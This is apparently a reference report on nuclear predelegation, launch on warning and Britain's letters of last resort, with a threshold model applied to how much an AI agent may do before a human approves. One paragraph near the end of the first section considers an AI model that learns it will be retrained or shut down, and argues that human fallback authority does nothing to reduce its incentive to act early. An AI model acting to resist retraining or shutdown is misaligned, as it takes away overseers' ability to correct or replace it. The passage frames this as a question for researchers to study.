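# Survivable fallback authority and the pressure to let AI systems act first

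## How fear of losing control creates pressure to act early

A survivable fallback authority is an arrangement which guarantees that legitimate human control will still work after an attack, a failure or a mistake. The fallback may be a person, an office or a procedure, for example a deputy who inherits the power to give orders, or an engineer with a separate way into a company's servers. It is survivable if it can still function after the event it exists to handle. Nuclear strategists have worried about the lack of such guarantees since the 1950s, because a leader who expects to lose the power to respond has a reason to respond too soon, or to authorise someone else in advance to respond. Organisations that use AI face a similar choice when they decide how much an AI system may do before a human approves.

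The nuclear version has come close to happening. Early on 9 November 1979, William Odom, a military assistant, telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, to say that the Soviet Union had launched some 250 missiles at the United States. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have between three and seven minutes to order retaliation. He waited for a second call to confirm the launch. In that call, Odom raised the number to 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to ring the president, Odom called again to say that the other warning systems showed nothing. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, gives this account in his memoirs, and the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) presents it alongside declassified documents. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates the call to 3 June 1980, during a later false alarm.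 In the November incident, a software simulation of a Soviet attack had appeared on the live display at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command. NORAD's commander later conceded that nobody could reproduce the fault.

Suppose a company runs an AI agent, meaning an AI model that uses software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. The agent watches the company's servers overnight and detects traffic that could be an intruder copying the customer database. Cutting off the affected machines at once would stop a thief, but if the traffic is only a backup job, it would needlessly close the company's online shop for the morning. The agent could instead wait for the engineer on call, who may take forty minutes to answer. The company has to choose the rule beforehand, without knowing whether the traffic will be a theft or a backup.

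Both cases involve use-or-lose pressure, the temptation to use a capability now because it may be gone later. Carter could have lost his missiles and his ability to command them. The company could lose its chance to stop the theft. One way to relieve the pressure is predelegation, which means giving permission in advance to act without further approval if stated conditions occur. In this report, preemptive autonomy means predelegation to an AI system because people fear that humans will be too slow or out of reach.

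### Second strikes, launch on warning and the always/never dilemma

Strategists' first answer to use-or-lose pressure was the second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A country that is sure of its second strike can wait to see whether a warning is true. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) that a force able to survive an attack was perhaps the most important requirement, partly because it made a country better able to avoid accidental wars and wars begun on a false alarm. The United States spreads its long-range weapons across land-based missiles, submarines and bombers so that no single attack can destroy all three.

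But weapons that survive an attack are of little use if nobody with the authority to launch them survives too. Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral who commanded NORAD, makes this point in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*. Only the president can order a launch, and if the president dies before doing so, Winnefeld expects it to be very hard to get a usable decision from a successor.

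That gap is one reason for launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. In the late 1970s, American planners added such an option, called "launch under attack", to the nuclear war plan. Odom himself objected in an autumn 1979 memorandum (National Security Archive, 2019) that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that an attack was under way, and that the American missiles would land on empty Soviet silos anyway.

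Events in the following months support his first objection. NORAD computers produced three more false alerts in May and June 1980. The Pentagon blamed the June ones on a failed 46-cent chip, which put the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter to expect more such errors and to trust in "human safeguards", the people who read the data. That makes four false alarms and no real attack in about seven months, a base rate that matters when judging a single warning that looks convincing.

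Winnefeld lays out four possible outcomes in a grid, based on whether the attack is real and whether the president launches at once. Two are disasters that a better system ought to prevent: a real attack that goes unanswered because the president was unsure, and an irrevocable launch against an attack that never happened. In his view, time pressure makes both more likely because it leaves the president thinking that the only choices are to fire immediately or do nothing.

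Political scientist Peter Feaver named the underlying conflict the "always/never" dilemma. Nuclear weapons should always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and never otherwise. An article in War on the Rocks explains that deterrence seems to need certain retaliation even after a surprise attack, while political control needs firm barriers against accidents and unauthorised launches. Measures that serve one aim tend to damage the other. A commander who already holds launch codes can retaliate after the capital is destroyed, but can also fire by mistake. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that states that lean towards "always" by letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis make nuclear use more likely, even if neither side crosses the other's declared red lines.

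### Schelling on the fear of surprise attack

So far the leader has worried about an enemy with fixed intentions, but Schelling considered what happens when the enemy is worried too. His paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), written for the RAND Corporation and later a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition), opens with a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both men would be happy for the burglar to leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot, and so on. It seems that these suspicions should reinforce one another until someone fires.

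Schelling asked whether two calculating players could reason themselves into a fight this way, and his answer was mostly no. In his example, mutual restraint is worth 1 to each side and simultaneous attack is worth 0. If one side attacks while the other waits, the attacker gains 0.5 and the victim loses 0.5. He then gave each side a known probability of attacking when it should not, through irrationality, misread preferences or accident. If that probability is 0.2 on both sides, restraint is still worth 0.64 and attacking only 0.4, so both hold back and both know that the other will. Once one side's probability passes 0.5, the other does better to attack, and then both do. Fear of the other side's fear adds nothing to the danger, which either stays at its starting level or jumps to certainty.

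Schelling found two ways to bring back the spiral of mutual fear. The first assumes that the players are nervous, so each is more likely to shoot when frightened, and seeing this frightens the other. The second depends only on imperfect warning systems, which may mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber. For a given budget, each side can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. A side that grows more worried lowers the amount of evidence that will trigger a response, even though it hasn't decided to attack. Its opponent is then more likely to be fired on by mistake, and generally has reason to lower its own threshold.

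This second version is the one that bears on delegation, because lowering the evidence needed for a response is an instruction given ahead of time. It is also hard for outsiders to check, since they can see that a radar exists but not the orders that set how long its operators will wait before trusting it. Schelling concluded that two sides would struggle to enforce an agreement to be less jumpy, and suggested that the richer one might do well to pay for improvements to the other's warning system.

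### Vulnerable command systems

Press (2019), in *NC3 and Crisis Instability*, shifts the concern from the weapons to the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems that direct them. A country that doubts its command system would survive can raise its alert level, but its forces are then readier to fire on a false warning. It can also disperse its missiles, but this helps against an attack on the leadership only if someone below the leadership can launch them. Dispersal therefore tends to widen launch authority and increase the risk of unauthorised use. Missiles leaving their bases and emergency radio networks coming on the air also look much the same to an enemy whether the country is protecting itself or preparing to strike.

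An attacker can create pressure to act early without destroying the command system. A delay of a few minutes could give other weapons time to reach the missiles, so a country may interpret even a modest disruption as the start of a disarming strike.

Press expects the problem to get worse. Better sensors and more accurate weapons threaten command posts, and he estimates that even the United States has only a few dozen critical ones, compared with hundreds of targets among its delivery systems. Almost every major American military operation since 1991 has begun with strikes on radars, communications and leaders. In a war with a nuclear power, such strikes might unintentionally cripple nuclear command. Countries such as Pakistan, North Korea and Russia also rely on nuclear weapons to halt a conventional war that they are losing. Controlled nuclear use in the middle of a war is far harder for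 a command system than a single prearranged retaliation, so less damage could push these countries into alerts, dispersal and predelegation. Press bases his argument on technology and doctrine rather than on a crisis in which this happened. The steps he describes are plausible, but we can only guess how strongly a real government would feel pushed to take them.

### A threshold for acting early

A short calculation can hold most of this reasoning. The model below is this reference's own illustration, with invented numbers, though its shape is an old one. It has five quantities:

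- *p* is the chance that the warning is real.
- *L* is the loss from waiting if it is real.
- *s* is the share of *L* that the fallback prevents.
- *F* is the cost of acting on a false alarm.
- *r* is the share of *F* that the decision-maker can undo afterwards.

Someone who waits runs the risk that the warning was real. The fallback prevents part of the loss and leaves (1 − s)L, so the expected loss from waiting is p(1 − s)L. Someone who acts runs the opposite risk, and after undoing what they can, their expected loss is (1 − p)(1 − r)F. Acting early pays when the first figure is larger than the second, which rearranges to:

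p > (1 − r)F / [(1 − r)F + (1 − s)L]

Let a false alarm cost 100 and a missed attack 900.

| Arrangement | Loss left if waiting was wrong | Cost left if acting was wrong | Acting pays when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fallback, no undo | 900 | 100 | 0.10 |
| Fallback only (s = 0.9) | 90 | 100 | 0.53 |
| Undo only (r = 0.9) | 900 | 10 | 0.011 |
| Both (s = 0.9, r = 0.9) | 90 | 10 | 0.10 |

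With neither protection, a one-in-ten chance that the attack is real is enough to justify acting. A surviving fallback authority that saves 90 percent of what waiting would lose raises that threshold to better than even odds, which favours waiting. On its own, the ability to undo 90 percent of the harm from acting on a false alarm lowers the threshold to little more than one in a hundred, which favours acting. With both in place at 90 percent, the threshold returns to one in ten, because it depends on *r* and *s* only through the ratio of (1 − r) to (1 − s).

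The two protections are still useful together. At a probability of 0.10, they reduce the expected loss from 90 to 9, whichever option the decision-maker chooses. But the decision-maker is just as inclined to act as before. On this model, installing an undo system will not make people more patient.

An earlier version of the formula appears in a footnote in Schelling's chapter, which compares the odds of being attacked with the loss from wrongly attacking divided by the loss from wrongly holding back. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, defined a "critical risk", the probability of an enemy strike above which a country would rather strike first. It equals the gap in value between no war and striking first, divided by the gap between no war and being struck first. If peace is worth 0, striking first −100 and being struck first −1,000, the critical risk is 0.10, the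 same as in the top row of the table. Ellsberg warned that when a country's critical risk is low, even the kind of highly ambiguous signal that every warning system occasionally produces could make attack look rational. His main remedy was for each side to protect its retaliatory forces without adding to its ability to strike first, so that the other side would gain little from a surprise attack.

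Winnefeld's own proposal uses both terms of the model. Under "decide under attack", as he calls it, a president who is unsure could order a retaliation that begins only after a few hours. The president would recall the order if the warning turned out to be false, and the forces would carry it out if the attack was real and the president died. The delayed order acts as a fallback, so it raises the threshold for an immediate launch, which nobody can take back. Because the delayed order can be recalled, its own threshold is very low, and presidents would presumably issue it on weaker evidence than they would need for an immediate launch. The proposal depends on the recall working, and Winnefeld accepts that it could fail if a false warning and a launch order coincided with the loss of the whole command system, or of the president with no successor at hand. He judges that combination far less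 likely than a president wavering in the crucial minutes, which he has seen in many exercises.

### From acting to delegating

The same calculation applies to the decision to give an agent authority in advance. Here *p* is the chance that an event does its damage before a human can approve a response, *L* is the loss if that happens while the agent has no permission to act, and *F* is the harm from the agent's mistaken actions when a human would have had time to decide.

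For the company and its overnight agent, we keep the costs at 100 and 900 and assume that one intrusion in four would move too fast for the engineer on call. With no fallback and no undo, the threshold is 0.10, and the company should let the agent act alone. If the company then sets up a second engineer with independent access, who reliably prevents nine-tenths of the damage, the threshold rises to 0.53 and the agent should wait for approval. If the company also adds software that restores wrongly disconnected machines within minutes, it should again let the agent act alone.

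Unlike the president's single response to one warning, a standing permission covers every alarm for as long as it lasts, so *F* should include all the mistakes the agent will make in that time. A company that counts only a typical mistake will set its threshold too low.

### What the model leaves out

People act on what they believe *s* to be. Suppose a fallback would prevent 90 percent of the loss, but the president has never seen it tested and believes it would prevent only half. The president's threshold is then 0.18 rather than 0.53, and most of the benefit is lost. The opposite error is worse in a different way, because a leader who trusts a broken fallback will wait and then find that it doesn't work. A secret or unrehearsed fallback may therefore do little to reduce the pressure to act early, however well it would work.

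The model also treats *p* as given, although an adversary's choices largely determine it. A fallback that the enemy knows about can lower *p* by reducing the gain from a surprise attack, which is why Winnefeld wants the delayed-response option made public. But the enemy may instead target the fallback. Ellsberg gives an example of how a step that looks protective can increase the pressure to strike first. The United States places fixed, unprotected, slow-reacting missiles in Europe. A Soviet surprise attack could easily destroy them, so they barely reduce what the Soviet Union would gain by striking first. But they would be dangerous in an American first strike, so they make waiting look worse to Moscow and striking look better to Washington, which lowers the critical risk for both sides.

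No fallback, including a second strike, can undo the destruction of a city. This matters less for launch on warning than for a first strike, because firing back doesn't stop warheads already in flight. The city is lost either way, and waiting mainly risks the power to retaliate, which a survivable force and a survivable authority can preserve almost entirely. A leader considering a first strike hopes to save the cities themselves by destroying the enemy's missiles before they launch. For that purpose, *s* is close to zero however many submarines and successors survive. Fallback authority therefore does much more to reduce the fear of being unable to reply than the fear of being hit.

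### How rarely the fear starts a war

Preemptive wars are rare, which suggests that the pressure to act early is weaker than the discussion so far implies. In a 1995 article subtitled "Preemptive Wars Almost Never Happen", the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three in a century, as reported in Betts's *Striking First* (2003): the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and Israel's attack on its neighbours in June 1967. A RAND study also called *Striking First* (2006) describes the 1967 war as arguably the only unambiguous case.

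In a preemptive war, the attacker strikes first because it believes the enemy is about to attack. In a preventive war, the attacker fights now because it expects to fight on worse terms later. *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley 2006) counts the two kinds together and finds that they make up about 29 percent of the 79 major wars between states since Napoleon, with a range of 19 to 33 percent depending on the coding rules. That is compatible with Reiter's result if most of them were preventive, as both Betts and the RAND study say. Preemptive wars are therefore very rare, even though preventive wars are fairly common.

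Betts's explanation fits the threshold model well. The harm from starting a war is certain, but an enemy attack never is, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to strike. War has an enormous *F*, and almost none of it can be undone. Israel in 1967 is an exception that the model would lead one to expect. Betts says the evidence of a coming Arab attack was about as good as such evidence ever gets. An Arab offensive could have split Israel apart within its borders at the time, and Israel could not keep its reservists mobilised for long without ruining its economy. It therefore had a high *p* and no real fallback.

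Reiter's finding seriously weakens the claim that fear of losing the chance to act regularly drives leaders into war. It also means that survivable fallbacks have fewer such wars to prevent, and that researchers have very few cases in which to test whether they prevent them. But Reiter counted only wars, not alerts, dispersals or orders given in advance. Leaders are probably much readier to take these steps, which have far smaller immediate consequences than war and seem easy to reverse. Such steps can still end badly. The European powers of 1914 had built their plans around rapid mobilisation, and once one of them mobilised, the others felt they had to follow. An AI agent disconnecting a server is more like these preparatory steps than a declaration of war, so the rarity of preemptive war is weak evidence that companies will be slow to delegate.

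### Who stands to lose control

The argument so far has mostly been about human leaders, who may die, lose their communications or run out of time. A successor or procedure that can still give a valid order would reassure them, provided they know about it before the crisis.

A subordinate cut off from orders cannot tell whether silence means peace, a broken radio or a dead government. A surviving leader can't help unless the subordinate knows the leader is alive, so the subordinate needs a second channel, or clear instructions for when every channel fails. Automated systems have the same problem. Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership was dead, used loss of contact with the leaders as one of its conditions for launch. A company also has to decide whether an AI agent that loses contact with its operators should stop or carry on.

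An AI model facing replacement is in a different position from either of these. "Fear" is at best a loose word here, but researchers can study whether a model behaves differently when it has information that its developer is about to retrain it or shut it down. If it does, the loss at stake is the model's own ability to keep pursuing whatever its training has led it to pursue. A surviving human authority does not reduce that loss and may well make the replacement final, so *s* is zero for the model. Humans who can always regain control may limit what a model could achieve by acting early, but the reason a fallback would reassure a president does not apply to the model.

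## Nuclear orders given in advance: Eisenhower's predelegation and Britain's letters of last resort

If a nuclear attack kills a president, the surviving commanders may have weapons but no orders. The United States and Britain both dealt with this by writing orders in advance. From the late 1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower secretly allowed a few senior officers to use nuclear weapons if an attack came and they could not get a decision from him. British prime ministers write a sealed letter to the captain of each British missile submarine, to be opened only if the British state seems to have been destroyed. Both are forms of predelegation, but an American commander might have had to use his authority within minutes, while a British captain would have days.

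### What Eisenhower authorised

Eisenhower's predecessor, Harry Truman, kept nuclear decisions to himself. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, his defence chiefs asked him to move the atomic bombs from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to the armed services. He refused and told them that the bomb "isn't a military weapon", according to a diary entry included in Burr's *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (2020).

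Eisenhower gave up some of that control in stages. On 18 April 1956 he approved the use of nuclear weapons against an air attack on American territory. He approved a much broader authorisation on 22 May 1957. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, written in 1958 by James Lay, executive secretary of the National Security Council, lists what it covered. It extended to defence of the United States against attack by sea as well as by air, defence of American forces abroad against the "Sino-Soviet Bloc", and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. None of the new powers took effect until the Defense Department had written detailed instructions, the State Department had agreed to them and Eisenhower had approved them. This process took more than two years.

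Under the February 1957 draft of *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, as summarized by Wellerstein (2020), a commander could act alone if he was unable to get a decision from the president or judged that there was no time to seek one. The second ground is looser, because a commander with a working telephone could still decide that the call would take too long.

The instructions run to 23 pages and are dated between 28 January 1959 and 12 May 1960. Burr (2001) published them, with some passages still censored, in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. The authorised officers included the heads of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers, and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. Under the 1957 authorisation, the power could extend no lower than the commander of a numbered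 army, fleet or air force. The Secretary of Defense could also order retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States if he could not reach the president or a successor (National Security Archive, 2001).

Four kinds of attack qualified:

- a submarine launching missiles at the United States
- an air or missile attack on a major American force
- a major assault on an area abroad that such a force occupied
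- a nuclear attack on the United States itself

A skirmish did not count. The attackers had to show an "evident intention" of making a major force "militarily ineffective".

None of the listed attacks on forces abroad had to be nuclear. Burr points out that if Warsaw Pact tanks overwhelmed the American army in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have been the first to use nuclear weapons. Eisenhower had reservations about this, but it matched NATO plans, which in the 1950s assumed early nuclear use in any large war in central Europe. He also thought such an attack unlikely because he believed Soviet leaders would not choose their own destruction. There was also a use-or-lose problem, because a retreating army could lose its nuclear weapons along with its positions.

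### How Eisenhower tightened the wording

Eisenhower edited the drafts for almost two years, mainly to keep commanders from using the authority in response to a small incident. At a meeting on 27 June 1958 he objected that giving the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that the need for speed might require more delegation. He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, expected allied governments to find out anyway, and feared that they would restrict American weapons on their soil or ask American forces to leave.

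Lay found several weaknesses in the August 1958 draft. It defined an attack as a major assault posing an immediate and vital threat, but gave the example of a single submarine trying to slip into an American port. It let commanders assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack was Soviet or Chinese, when it might belong to a Middle Eastern country. It also allowed commanders to use nuclear weapons against attacking forces inside Soviet bloc territory. Lay wrote that with long-range weapons, that kind of defence could become equivalent to retaliation.

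The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President, and Department of State* records that Eisenhower raised similar worries on 19 December 1958. He asked whether the instructions applied only if the enemy had used nuclear weapons. Gordon Gray, his national security assistant, replied that they covered any attack that threatened to destroy American forces overseas. Eisenhower then imagined an enemy submarine putting two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, and asked whether the commander would decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of the fleet. He also brought up the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937, as the sort of incident he did not want to grow into a major war. Donald Quarles, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, assured him that the paper contained only principles and that Eisenhower would approve each commander's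 instructions separately. Eisenhower did not sign the letter but kept it to study.

By then the draft had an important new limit, which barred American forces from pursuing an attacker into the Soviet Union unless the United States itself had come under attack. They could pursue an attacker into other territory. In November 1959 Eisenhower wrote to Thomas Gates, Quarles's successor, that he did not want the wording to give the armed forces "license" to use the weapons. He asked Gates to meet the commanders in person to make sure they all understood the instructions the same way.

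The order that the Joint Chiefs of Staff (JCS) sent to Strategic Air Command (SAC) in late 1959 granted a fallback authority rather than a transfer of power. In the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the permission is "effective only until it is possible to communicate with the President" or someone empowered to act for him. Each commander also had to make sure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation". Commanders could retaliate for an attack on the United States only if procedures approved by the president confirmed that a nuclear attack had occurred. A radar warning was not enough, so on paper this policy was slower than launch on warning.

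Under the expiry clause, a president who regains contact after an hour can take back the authority, but he cannot recall missiles that have already been launched. The clause works best for bombers, which can turn round, and for a commander who has not yet acted. It also depends on the commander continuing to try the telephone when he has good reason to think that nobody is left to answer.

Eisenhower's position was not entirely consistent. In August 1958 he told John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that the larger weapons were for "great retaliatory action" and that "this is not for military officers to authorize" (State Department, *Memorandum of Conference with the President*). Yet sixteen months later the head of Strategic Air Command had instructions for ordering that retaliation if he could not reach anyone. Perhaps Eisenhower saw a difference between deciding on retaliation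 and carrying out a decision he had already made. This is a guess, which the censored passages may settle.

### The 1960s: the same authority, then a smaller response

On 19 January 1961, the day before John F. Kennedy took office, Eisenhower's staff secretary, General Andrew Goodpaster, showed Kennedy the book of advance authorisations. Within days McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned him that a subordinate commander facing a large Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the president. Kennedy did not change the instructions. Burr attributes this to Kennedy's reluctance to reverse a major military decision by the general who had commanded the D-Day landings. The instructions therefore applied throughout the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

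Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, came to dislike the predelegation instructions. In January 1963, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), he told colleagues that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide how to respond. Even so, in March 1964 he recommended that Lyndon Johnson approve an updated version, which Johnson understood to be "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

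That September the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, made predelegation an election issue, and Johnson said publicly that he alone controlled nuclear weapons. Bundy advised him to correct the statement, which he did not do. The next day Bundy, in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)*, summarised what the instructions allowed:

| Situation | Must the commander try to reach the president? | Permitted targets |
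|---|---|---|
| Air or space nuclear attack on the US | No, if the delay would make it impossible to stop | Military targets in the air |
| Imminent missile attack from the sea | No, if the delay would make it impossible to stop | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the US has happened | Yes, with every effort | The Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major US forces abroad or at sea | Yes, with every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

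Commanders had the most freedom where a mistake would do the least harm. Bundy traced this to Eisenhower's belief that using a nuclear weapon was much less serious when it would hit only military forces. The threshold model leads to the same conclusion, because a less harmful false alarm lowers the probability needed to justify acting. The same reasoning supports advance authorisation in cyber defence, where a mistake by the defender may only block a connection.

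The qualifying phrase in the last row is more troubling. To save forces that are about to collapse, a commander may stop trying to reach the president, so the duty to consult is weakest when commanders are under the most pressure to use their weapons before losing them.

In October 1968 Johnson's advisers recommended changing the instructions, by then code-named "Furtherance". According to *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012), if the president died or disappeared during an attack, the existing plan called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, whichever of them was responsible, and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. "This was dangerous," Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, said in notes held by the National Security Archive. The new version allowed a limited response against the country responsible,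 and answered a conventional attack with conventional weapons. The Joint Chiefs agreed, and Johnson approved the change the next day.

Those notes are hard to reconcile with Bundy's summary, which does not mention China and in which an attack on forces abroad does not lead to strikes on the Soviet Union. Burr suggests that the "plan" under discussion may have been a wider war plan that the commanders would have carried out, rather than the instructions themselves. If he is right, commanders who met the conditions in Eisenhower's carefully worded instructions would then have followed a much cruder plan.

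### Survivable command and the persistence of predelegation

American command became harder to destroy soon after Eisenhower approved the instructions. A Navy study in the 1950s had concluded that the nuclear-powered submarine was the only missile launcher with an "assurance of survival when deployed in small numbers", and the first Polaris missile submarine went on patrol in November 1960. McNamara backed a force of 41, each with 16 missiles, partly because they could be held in reserve to threaten Soviet cities after a Soviet first strike. From February 1961, Strategic Air Command always kept an aircraft called Looking Glass in the air, carrying a general and a battle staff who could take over if its headquarters in Nebraska was destroyed. The Navy's E-6 Mercury aircraft has a similar purpose today. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, describes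 it as a survivable communication link from the president.

Planning for the loss of the president moved more slowly. Eisenhower had relocation sites such as Mount Weather in Virginia, an emergency satchel later known as the "football", and an agreement that Vice President Richard Nixon would take over if he was incapacitated. Nixon had his own satchel-holder, but Kennedy made no such arrangement for Johnson. When Johnson discussed the succession with the Joint Chiefs in March 1964, a military aide noted that, with no vice president, the power would be "in McNamara's hands", although by law the Speaker of the House came next. Work on much more elaborate plans for preserving a government began under Jimmy Carter and continued under Ronald Reagan. Even so, Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, said in 1981 that most of the people in line for the presidency knew almost nothing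 about nuclear command.

Predelegation does not appear, from the public record, to have shrunk during these decades, even though it should have if a survivable command system makes advance permission unnecessary. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and leading scholar of nuclear command, said in the BloombergQuint interview *Trump and the Nuclear Football* (2017) that every president from Eisenhower to Reagan signed secret predelegation instructions, although Kennedy "straddled the issue". That includes Carter, who had submarines, airborne command posts and the beginnings of the new continuity plans. Declassified documents cover the period only up to 1968, so the claim about later presidents rests largely on Blair's research.

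Blair also reported that President Bill Clinton and his defence secretary, William Perry, quietly rolled back predelegation around 1993, but left the launch codes with the military. But the Los Angeles Times' 1998 report *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* quotes unnamed sources who said that some elements still existed. In 2016 a State Department advisory board wrote that there was no predelegation. It added that arrangements for when nobody could reach the senior leadership, the case for which Eisenhower wrote his instructions, "might be an exception".

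This is a serious problem for the simple claim that better fallbacks lead to less advance permission. Even the apparent decline in 1993 is poor evidence for the claim. The Soviet Union had recently collapsed, making a surprise attack much less likely, and that alone could explain the decline.

Predelegation persisted partly because most of the American measures protected weapons and radio links, not the civilian who was supposed to use them. A submarine that survives an attack still needs an order. The general on Looking Glass could keep the force connected after Washington was gone, but if no president or successor was alive, he could give a valid order only if someone had authorised him beforehand. An airborne command post with no civilian on board therefore makes predelegation more useful. Only a successor whom the forces can reach and recognise would replace predelegation, and Burr notes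 that it is still not public whether the continuity plans have replaced it.

Predelegation may also have had some of the effect that the thesis attributes to fallback authority. A president who knows that commanders can retaliate after his death has a higher *s* in the threshold model, and so less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. But predelegation also gives officers an authority that they could misuse or exercise by mistake, which moves the danger from the White House to the field. Some sixty years after Looking Glass first flew, Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, was still calling for a command system robust enough to make retaliation certain. He proposed to combine it with removing first use and launch on warning from the president's options, instead of relying on predelegation.

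The response that commanders could order became smaller in 1968. Burr links this to the nuclear stalemate with the Soviet Union, since a massive strike on the wrong country, or in response to an accident, would now bring massive retaliation. The change reflects a rise in *F*, the harm from acting wrongly, and had little to do with any improvement in American command.

### Britain's sealed letters

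Britain has kept at least one missile submarine on patrol at all times since 1969. Soon after taking office, each prime minister receives a briefing on what the missiles would do and then writes four identical letters by hand, one for each submarine. Each letter goes into a safe on its submarine. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened, so only the prime minister who wrote them knows what they contained.

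The historian Peter Hennessy and later press accounts describe four options. The prime minister can tell the captain to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use his own judgement, or to put the submarine under the command of an ally, usually said to be the United States or Australia. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, later told Hennessy that he would have ordered retaliation if necessary, but could never have forgiven himself.

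The letters are the last fallback. The prime minister also names deputies who can authorise a launch if he or she is dead, and the captain would expect to hear from one of them. The full list of checks required before a captain may open the safe is secret, but accounts broadly agree that the captain must lose contact with naval headquarters, fail to restore it and then look for other signs that Britain is still functioning. The best-known sign is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting, and the captain is said to listen for several days.

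The captain can wait because nothing is about to destroy his missiles. Even an enemy that has flattened London does not know where the submarine is, and the missiles will work just as well days later. In the model's terms, he loses almost nothing by waiting another day, while *p*, the chance that the catastrophe is real, moves towards zero or one as he listens. A faulty radar or a 46-cent chip could not produce days of silence on every channel. Other faults might, such as damage to the submarine's own receivers, but the crew would have time to look for them.

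Waiting leaves some problems unsolved. The prime minister writes the letter without knowing who will attack, why, or what will be left to save. An order to retaliate is not much use if the captain cannot tell which country was responsible, and he may have only his submarine's sensors and whatever foreign broadcasts he can pick up to help him find out.

Britain also had an arrangement much closer to Eisenhower's when its forces were easier to destroy. In the early 1960s its nuclear weapons were mainly on bombers, at airfields that Soviet missiles could hit within minutes of a warning. A directive of September 1962 allowed the head of RAF Bomber Command to send the bombers into the air, where he could still recall them, and to look for the prime minister or a deputy. In the last resort, once he had confirmed that a nuclear attack had landed on Britain, he could order retaliation on his own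 responsibility. After submarines took over the role in 1969, nobody had to launch aircraft before making a decision. This change fits better than anything in the American record with the idea that survivable forces allow slower delegation. But it is a single case, and it is unclear whether an officer ashore kept some similar authority afterwards.

### Comparing the two

| | American instructions, 1959–60 | British letters |
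|---|---|---|
| Who may act | Several senior commanders, and the Secretary of Defense for retaliation | The captain of a submarine at sea |
| Trigger | A major attack, with no time or no means to get a decision | Apparent destruction of the government and its command system |
| Time to decide | Possibly minutes | Days |
| First nuclear use possible? | Yes, against a large conventional attack | Not by design |
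| What outsiders knew | Nothing official until the 1990s | That the letters exist, but not what they say |

Secrecy made the American arrangement a weaker deterrent than it could have been. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command for the Pentagon around 1960, later called the secrecy paradoxical, since an enemy tempted to kill the president would hesitate only if it knew that the generals could still retaliate. Britain is open about the existence of its letters but keeps their contents secret, so an enemy planning to destroy London has to allow for retaliation even if the prime minister has privately decided against it.

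The risk that delegation adds depends partly on when it happens. Arceneaux sorts nuclear states by when lower-level commanders get the practical ability to use the weapons: in peacetime, early in a crisis, or only late, after heavy fighting. With peacetime delegation, a weapon may go off by accident, or a commander may fire without permission because enemy forces are about to overrun him. If delegation happens early in a crisis, the preparations can look like the start of an attack, and officers gain influence just as information becomes least reliable. Late delegation avoids most of these problems but leaves the always/never dilemma in place, because it makes it easier for an enemy to prevent any reply at all.

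Eisenhower's system carried the peacetime risk, at least for weapons already with forces abroad. At the December 1958 meeting, he complained of an "increasing lack of control" as the military spread weapons around the world. General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that weapons kept further away might not arrive in time.

The authority may also have spread to lower-ranking officers. Eisenhower did not want commanders to pass it down without his approval, but Ellsberg found that the Pacific commander in Hawaii, who lost contact with Washington for part of most days, had given similar permission to officers below him. They often lost contact with Hawaii. In *Minor officers ’had N-attack authority’*, a 1977 newspaper report on Papers Past, Ellsberg describes a major at Kunsan in South Korea who in 1960 had twelve planes, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb, and believed he could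 order them to their targets in Russia and China. Ellsberg is the main witness for this, and the major's belief does not prove what his orders allowed, but an officer in that position could have started a war by acting on such a belief.

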